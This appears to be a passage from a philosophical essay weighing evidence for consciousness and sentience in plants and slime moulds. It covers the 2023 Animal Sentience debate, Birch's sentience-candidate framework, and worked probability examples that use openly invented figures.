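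Forsman and Jussila point out that some emotional processes in people take place without awareness. They also distinguish emotions from reflexes, because an emotion leaves time to prepare several responses as the situation becomes clearer. They think a plant's reaction to stress is more like an emotion than a reflex, because it depends on the plant's condition and the other stresses it faces. They then reinterpret twelve claims about plant consciousness that Mallatt and colleagues had rejected. For example, they explain apparent learning and anticipation as effects of emotion that do not require consciousness.

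The proposal avoids treating complex behaviour as proof of feeling, but it is not clear what the word "emotion" adds. The reaction of *C. elegans* to a repellent also depends on how hungry it is, and a circuit of five neurons may explain that. Forsman and Jussila suggest recording electrical signals and analysing the small packets of material that plant cells release. These measurements would show that plants have a signalling system, but that is not disputed.

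The framework's proponents acknowledge that no experiment has tested it, and they leave open whether plants have some form of awareness without a brain. In their proposal, structure matters only for carrying signals, so a plant's lack of feedback or a command centre would not count against it. To make the proposal testable, they would need to specify a pattern of response that an emotion system would produce but ordinary stress signalling would not.

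## Deciding what a missing structure shows

Plants and slime moulds have no neurons, and nobody has found in them any of the structures that brain-based theories connect with consciousness. This could mean that they are not conscious, that they are very unlikely to be, or only that there is no reason to suppose they are. Writers on plants often switch between these conclusions, although each needs a different kind of support.

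### Excluded, unlikely or unsupported

An author who rules out consciousness because a structure is missing has to hold that consciousness cannot occur without that structure. Klein and Barron take this position when they write that an organism without the right centralised modelling "cannot be conscious". Brian Key's criterion also excludes anything without neurons.

If conscious organisms nearly always have a structure, that is enough to call consciousness very unlikely in an organism without it. Taiz and colleagues flatly deny plant consciousness in the title of their 2019 article, but call it "extremely unlikely" in their summary. In UC Santa Cruz's *Plants don’t think, they grow*, Taiz argues that if some animals lack consciousness, we can be "pretty confident" that plants do too. This adds little, because Feinberg and Mallatt judged those animals unconscious for lacking the same brain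 structures that plants lack. The biologist Ricard Solé thinks, on ecological grounds, that plants are unlikely to have evolved the cognitive complexity that feeling requires, because they stay in one place and adapt by changing shape.

The most modest verdict is that the evidence offered so far is not good enough, a judgement that needs no theory of what consciousness requires. In their 2023 commentary, Robinson and colleagues say that the published evidence does not support claims of plant sentience. Key and colleagues reach the same verdict about insects, though their criterion is stricter about plants.

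A single sentence can contain two of these verdicts. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1879 that without a distinct nervous system "we have no right to look for its product, consciousness" (quoted by the philosopher Chauncey Maher in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*, 2021). "No right to look" suggests only that we lack grounds for attributing consciousness, but if consciousness is the product of a nervous system, an organism without one cannot have it.

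### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 kinds of organism, of which 500 (5%) are conscious, and pick one at random. Suppose that 90% of the conscious kinds show some clever behaviour, such as finding a way round a barrier, and that 80% of the others show it too. If our organism shows the behaviour, it is one of 450 conscious kinds or 7,600 non-conscious ones, so the probability that it is conscious is

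450 / (450 + 7,600) = 5.6%

The behaviour barely raises the probability that an organism is conscious, because it is almost as common in organisms that aren't conscious as in those that are. Ten such behaviours would raise the probability to about 15%, but only if each were independent evidence. If one signalling system produced all ten, they would provide little more evidence than one behaviour.

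Now start again from 5%, and suppose we learn that the organism lacks a certain structure. If 10% of conscious kinds and 95% of the others lack it, the probability falls to

50 / (50 + 9,025) = 0.6%

But the structure may matter only in animals, and other organisms may be conscious without it. If 50% of conscious kinds lack it, the result is

250 / (250 + 9,025) = 2.7%

The organism is the same in both calculations, but the second result is nearly five times as high because we are less sure that consciousness needs the structure.

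The next table extends this, on the assumptions that the structure is either necessary for all consciousness or irrelevant to it, and that if it is irrelevant, 95% of organisms lack it.

| How sure we are that the structure is necessary | Probability that an organism without it is conscious |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 0% |

The absence of a structure rules out consciousness only for somebody who is completely certain that consciousness requires that structure. Somebody who is 90% sure should conclude that consciousness is very unlikely. The absence is still some evidence against consciousness for somebody who is undecided, and is uninformative only to somebody who is certain that the structure is irrelevant.

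A careless search also weakens the evidence. Suppose researchers would miss the structure half the time when it is there. With the original figures of 10% and 95%, their failure to find it would lower the probability from 5% to 2.9%, rather than 0.6%. This matters for electrical feedback in plants, which nobody seems to have looked for systematically.

The starting figure is also open to dispute. A person who begins at 50% would end at about 10% with the same evidence, or at 34% if they thought half of all conscious kinds lacked the structure. Opinion polls cannot settle where to start, because they measure how many people hold a view rather than how likely it is to be true. For example, *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (Terrill and Veit, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 7.23% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards accepting that some plants are conscious.

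### The 2023 exchange

In 2023 the journal *Animal Sentience* published an article by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, *Plant sentience? Between romanticism and denial*, followed by 30 commentaries and a reply. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo use "sentience" to mean the capacity for felt states of any kind. They argue that researchers leave plants out of the discussion because they believe plant behaviour is hardwired and because they underestimate plants' electrical signalling. If researchers are wrong on both points, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo say, scientists should investigate sentience in plants as rigorously as they do in animals.

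They support this with a long list of behaviours, which according to Terrill and Veit includes anticipating events, assessing risks, learning from experience and telling kin from strangers. One example from this literature is the vine *Boquila trifoliolata*, which imitates the leaves of the plant supporting it, apparently as a defence against herbivores.

The plant biologist Tom Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, accepts much of this. Plants can monitor their surroundings and adjust before they begin to starve, and Bennett is undecided whether to call this cognition. But he thinks Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reason badly when they write that, because plants have many abilities people used to credit only to animals, we have "no reason to assume that they are incapable of sentience too". Bennett objects that this amounts to saying that because one thing exists, we cannot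 rule out another.

This criticism is largely right. If someone denied that plants feel because their behaviour is inflexible, evidence of flexibility would remove that reason without giving us one to think that plants do feel. However, Bennett goes too far in saying that no amount of evidence for plant cognition could ever be evidence of sentience. A cognitive ability that was common in conscious organisms and rare in others would be good evidence. In the invented example, behaviour shown by 90% of conscious kinds and only 10% of the others would raise the probability of consciousness from 5% to 32%. It is difficult to find such an ability and to know how common it is in organisms that feel nothing.

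Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin, whom Terrill and Veit quote, argued that sceptics apply a double standard by accepting behaviour associated with human experience as evidence of experience in animals but not in plants. The charge would be fair if a pea and a bee passed the same test and only the bee got credit, but no plant has yet reliably passed the learning tests that bees pass, and the best-known result in peas failed to replicate. Giving the same behaviour different weight in different organisms can also be consistent. Leaning to one side is better evidence of pain in a dog than in a table with a short leg, because we know more about what else could make the table lean.

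The philosopher Jonathan Birch replied by applying the same standard to plants and animals. An animal embryo adjusts its growth to changing conditions, but biologists do not infer that it feels, because sentience in animals is a product of development and does not guide it. Birch concludes that flexible growth is not evidence of sentience in plants either. The comparison is imperfect because a plant acts mainly by growing, whereas an animal can also use muscles, so growth might serve some of the purposes in a plant that behaviour serves in an animal. But the embryo, like the severed spinal cord, is still a useful control, because if it feels nothing, flexible growth can happen without feeling.

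In *Plant sentience: The burden of proof* (2023), Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues found Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's article less speculative than earlier work. They objected, however, that the two wrote as if plants had to be either hardwired or sentient, preferred complicated explanations to simple ones and played down evidence against their view. Their main objection was that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo had not accepted the full burden of proof for an extraordinary claim.

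An extraordinary claim is one that starts with a very low probability. To raise a claim from 5% to 50%, the evidence must be 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From 1%, it must be 99 times as likely. None of the evidence from plants comes close to either figure. But the burden of proof depends on the claim. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo asked scientists to take a hypothesis seriously, which needs less support than saying that it is true. Those who say outright that plants cannot feel also have a burden of proof, because they must show that some structure plants lack is necessary for feeling.

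Two other commentators, Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach, suggested reversing the burden of proof by making plant sentience the null hypothesis, which researchers would hold until evidence refuted it. This would change who had to do the experiments, but it wouldn't change what the existing ones show. Terrill and Veit proposed a compromise in which sentience comes in degrees and plants may have a little of it, which they call "quasi-sentience". They point out that complex traits evolve gradually. But flight also evolved gradually, and most organisms don't fly at all, so gradual evolution gives no reason to think that the lineage leading to plants ever began to evolve sentience.

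Dołȩga and colleagues required evidence that plants have functional counterparts of the mechanisms behind sentient behaviour. They found no clear evidence that plants combine information about their own states and movements with memory and information about their surroundings. Their requirement is reasonable because it concerns what a mechanism does, so a plant could meet it without neurons. However, it still assumes that plant experience would depend on the same functions as ours.

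The philosopher Víctor Carranza-Pinedo asked whether evidence of valenced responses (responses that treat something as good or bad) is also evidence of valenced states. A root that grows away from salt treats it as bad in this sense, as does a slime mould plasmodium that avoids quinine. Absorbed chemicals may be enough to explain how the plasmodium stops avoiding quinine.

In their reply, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin (2023) returned to the double standard and warned against two opposite errors, treating plants like people and treating them like animals. They also conceded that "cognition, by itself, does not imply sentience" (quoted by Terrill and Veit), and said that plants could be cognitive without being sentient. This answers the complaint that they had left no middle ground between the hardwired and the sentient. It also means that listing more clever behaviours cannot make their case without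 explaining which behaviours indicate feeling, and why.

*A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) concluded that the debate could not progress by listing behavioural and physiological similarities between plants and animals. The neuroscientist Yoram Gutfreund had gone further in the exchange, arguing that the scientific method cannot settle which organisms are sentient. Bennett agreed that we can never know whether plants are sentient. If Gutfreund and Bennett mean that certainty is impossible, they are right, but the same is true of dogs, and few people conclude that there is no evidence about whether dogs are sentient.

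### Experimenting before defining

In *Experiment Rather Than Define* (2020), Maher objected to the argument from anatomy. He argued that Taiz and colleagues begged the question by relying on Feinberg and Mallatt, who surveyed only animals and assumed that nothing else was conscious. He also argued that a definition could not help. Taiz and colleagues defined consciousness as having any experience at all, which does not explain what it would be for a plant to have an experience.

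Maher advised researchers to try the methods of psychology on plants and see how well they work. They would repeat and improve experiments like Gagliano's, then move on to other kinds of learning. If the work is productive, they may arrive at a successor to the concept of consciousness that suits plants.

This is good advice, and the failed replication of the pea study is the kind of result that following it should produce. But experiments alone cannot settle whether an organism is conscious. If peas did learn by association, researchers would still disagree about whether such learning indicates experience, just as they do about the isolated spinal cord. A successor concept might also describe plants usefully but leave out feeling, which is what people were asking about.

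In his 2021 paper, Maher goes further and suggests that there may not yet be a fact of the matter about whether plants are conscious. He borrows a story from the philosopher Mark Wilson about islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. They call it a bird if they first see it in the sky, but a house if they first find it in the jungle with people sheltering inside. Both uses fit what they had meant by the words before, so nothing had settled whether an aeroplane was a "bird" before one arrived. Maher thinks "conscious" may be similarly unsettled for plants, because people have developed their use of the word around humans and creatures like them.

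As evidence, Maher points out that the word has changed its meaning since the seventeenth century and that competent speakers disagree about whether it applies to plants. But competent speakers also disagree about matters of fact that nobody has been able to check. Plausibly, nothing settled whether an aeroplane was a bird, since everyone could see the aeroplane and only the word was in doubt. With a plant, the doubt seems to be about whether it feels anything, which no choice of words would change. If Maher is still right, it is a mistake to ask how probable it is that a plant is conscious, because there is no fact for the probability to be about.

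### Presuming that all animals are conscious

The philosopher Kristin Andrews (2022), in *All Animals are Conscious*, criticises the usual way of deciding which animals are conscious, which is to list observable markers and check which animals have them. She argues that this method almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to study, even a sponge.

Andrews's main example is *C. elegans*. In a later paper, which she summarises on her website, she says that the worm's behaviour leaves researchers three options. They can accept that worms are conscious, reject the markers that worms have, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Elizabeth Irvine, who treated the worm as an unconscious control, took the second option, and Andrews takes the third. She thinks that researchers need a secure theory of consciousness to decide which animals are conscious,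 and that the way to get one is to assume that all animals are and study how their experiences differ.

Andrews wants this research to include very simple animals. Closer To Truth quotes her as warning that by looking only at other primates or mammals, "we may be overlooking the key piece to the consciousness puzzle". The presumption that animals are conscious is provisional, and in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews writes that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

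Presuming that worms are conscious until someone shows otherwise is a useful research policy, because scientists who assume that worms feel nothing will not look for differences between their conscious and unconscious behaviour. But the presumption is not evidence about worms. A theory that starts by assuming that worms are conscious, or that they aren't, would tend to reach the same conclusion. Researchers would have to test it on people, who can report what they experience, before trusting it on worms.

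The proposal covers only animals, and the reason for that limit is not obvious. Andrews mentions behaviours such as moving away from harmful stimuli and finding nutrients, which plants and slime moulds also do in their own ways. She could answer that all animals share an ancestor with animals that are certainly conscious, but so do plants, only further back. Sponges have no neurons, so anyone who presumes that they are conscious needs some reason other than the lack of a nervous system for not presuming the same of an oak.

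### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch asks what people should do while the question of sentience remains open. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he proposes replacing "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) calls a creature a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the creature's welfare and design precautions. A creature is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

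Adult insects, octopuses and many crabs and lobsters are candidates for sentience. Although *Portia* spiders take detours to reach prey, spiders are only investigation priorities because hardly anyone has tested them for signs of feeling.

Nematodes such as *C. elegans* are also investigation priorities. Birch does not think any nervous system is known to be too small for sentience, and he would not find sentient worms absurd. But he is unimpressed that hungry worms will cross a harmful barrier. In one version of the experiment, the barrier dries the worm out, and hunger probably makes it less sensitive to this danger through a single connection between two neurons. Birch contrasts this with hermit crabs, which put up with stronger electric shocks before leaving a better shell. The crab seems to represent how good its shell is and weigh this against the shock, whereas the worm responds only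 to conditions it can sense at the time.

Birch places plants and single-celled organisms in neither category. He accepts speculation about plant sentience in a seminar but not as a basis for serious practical decisions. He is equally critical of the evidence for sentient cells. Reber and Baluška relied on anecdotal observations from the early 1900s to claim that single cells learn to avoid things. They cited a magazine article as evidence of decision-making in bacteria, but its author had credited *E. coli* with free will only playfully. *Physarum* is a single cell, so it is in neither category either, though the evidence that it habituates is far better than the evidence Reber and Baluška cited.

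The philosopher Farhan Lakhany (2026) argues that Birch cannot be as neutral as he intends. Birch allows that reasonable people may believe that all living things are conscious. Yet he excludes plants for lack of a kind of evidence that would be irrelevant if being alive were enough. Without the demand for evidence, every organism would be a candidate, so the framework would guide nobody. But by keeping that demand, Birch takes a side.

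Lakhany is right that the demand for evidence is a commitment. But Birch's second condition would exclude plants even if all living things were conscious. If we knew that an oak felt something, we still would not know whether pruning hurt it or what would make it feel better, so we could not design a precaution. "Neither" is therefore best read as a judgement about whether the evidence can guide precautions, and it is compatible with thinking that plants might have some experience.

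### What would change the verdict on plants

Helen Tiffin, another commentator in the 2023 exchange, found no firm grounds for plant sentience but pointed out that scientists had only recently recognised sentience in some invertebrates. Birch sets two challenges that plants would have to meet to be recognised as sentient too.

He asks first for experimental results like those that changed opinion about octopuses, such as an injured octopus's preference for a place where it received a local anaesthetic. A plant version might let roots choose between two patches of soil, one of which the plant had encountered earlier while a wound was being treated with an anaesthetic. If wounded plants later grew towards that patch and unwounded plants did not, relief would be one possible explanation. Researchers would also need to test wounded plants given only water, and to show that the drug did not simply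 alter growth. Before any of this, they would need a plant that reliably learns to associate a place with a treatment.

Birch also asks for a plausible substrate, comparable to the central complex of an insect or the vertical lobe of an octopus. A network spread through the plant, rather than a single organ, would be a serious candidate if signals from different parts of the plant met in it, affected one another in both directions and then determined what the whole plant did. If a thorough search with sensitive methods found no such structure, the case against plant consciousness would be stronger, because the structure would be missing rather than just not yet found.

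Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023), in *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*, suggest looking for both conscious and unconscious processing in the same organism. Several leading theories describe consciousness by how it differs from unconscious processing, so a conscious organism should also process some things unconsciously. In a 2021 experiment on rhesus macaques, a clearly visible cue helped the monkeys locate a target, while a cue too faint or brief to see consciously slowed them down. A difference in strength alone would not be expected to produce opposite effects. For plants, Ivanchei and colleagues tentatively propose comparing stimuli that have only local effects with stimuli that make a larger part of the plant move together.

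That comparison would not be enough, because a simple threshold can produce the difference, as it does in the flytrap's trigger hairs. Plants would have to show something closer to the macaque result, with local and whole-plant processing of the same stimulus producing opposite responses. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than it is for macaques, whose result is persuasive largely because people show a similar pattern and can say which cues they saw.

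Research on people could also change the conclusion about plants. If people continued to report experiences while a drug or magnetic pulse blocked the relevant feedback in their brains, the lack of electrical feedback in plants would be much weaker evidence against plant consciousness. If every kind of experience disappeared with the feedback and returned with it, the lack would be stronger evidence, though extending the finding from human brains to all organisms would still require a further inference.

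### What would change the verdict on slime moulds

*Physarum* raises a different problem, because researchers can reproduce much of its behaviour but known mechanisms may already explain it. A new finding would have to show behaviour that flowing tubes, slime trails and absorbed chemicals can't explain.

The best candidate would be learning about a cue that leaves no chemical in the cell. An experimenter might pair a gentle vibration with food, leaving a gap between the two, and compare the plasmodium with others given both equally often but unpaired. Success would be evidence of an association that salt uptake cannot explain. It would still be weak evidence of feeling, because in experiments Birch describes, single neurons from a sea slug showed the simplest kind of operant learning, firing more often after a reward signal. More demanding forms of learning, such as using one learned cue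 to learn another, would be stronger evidence.

A trade-off like the hermit crab's would also be informative. The plasmodium would have to leave poor food more readily after finding better food elsewhere, when it could no longer detect either the better food or its own slime. Researchers would have to check that the widths of its tubes did not already bias it towards the better site. If the tube model, fitted to earlier trials, predicted the choice, they would not need to suppose that the cell was comparing values.

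Some results would weaken the case for consciousness in slime moulds without showing that they feel nothing. If trained plasmodia contained enough quinine to explain their tolerance, their habituation would look more like acclimatisation. If disabling a particular set of oscillators stopped a plasmodium from slowing down before an expected cold spell, the cell's most prediction-like behaviour would have a simple cause.

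An argument from missing feedback has to be more precise about *Physarum* than about peas, because neighbouring tubes influence one another's rhythm in both directions, which gives the whole cell a kind of feedback. A supporter of recurrent processing would have to say what else feedback must do to produce experience, and then look for that in a plasmodium.
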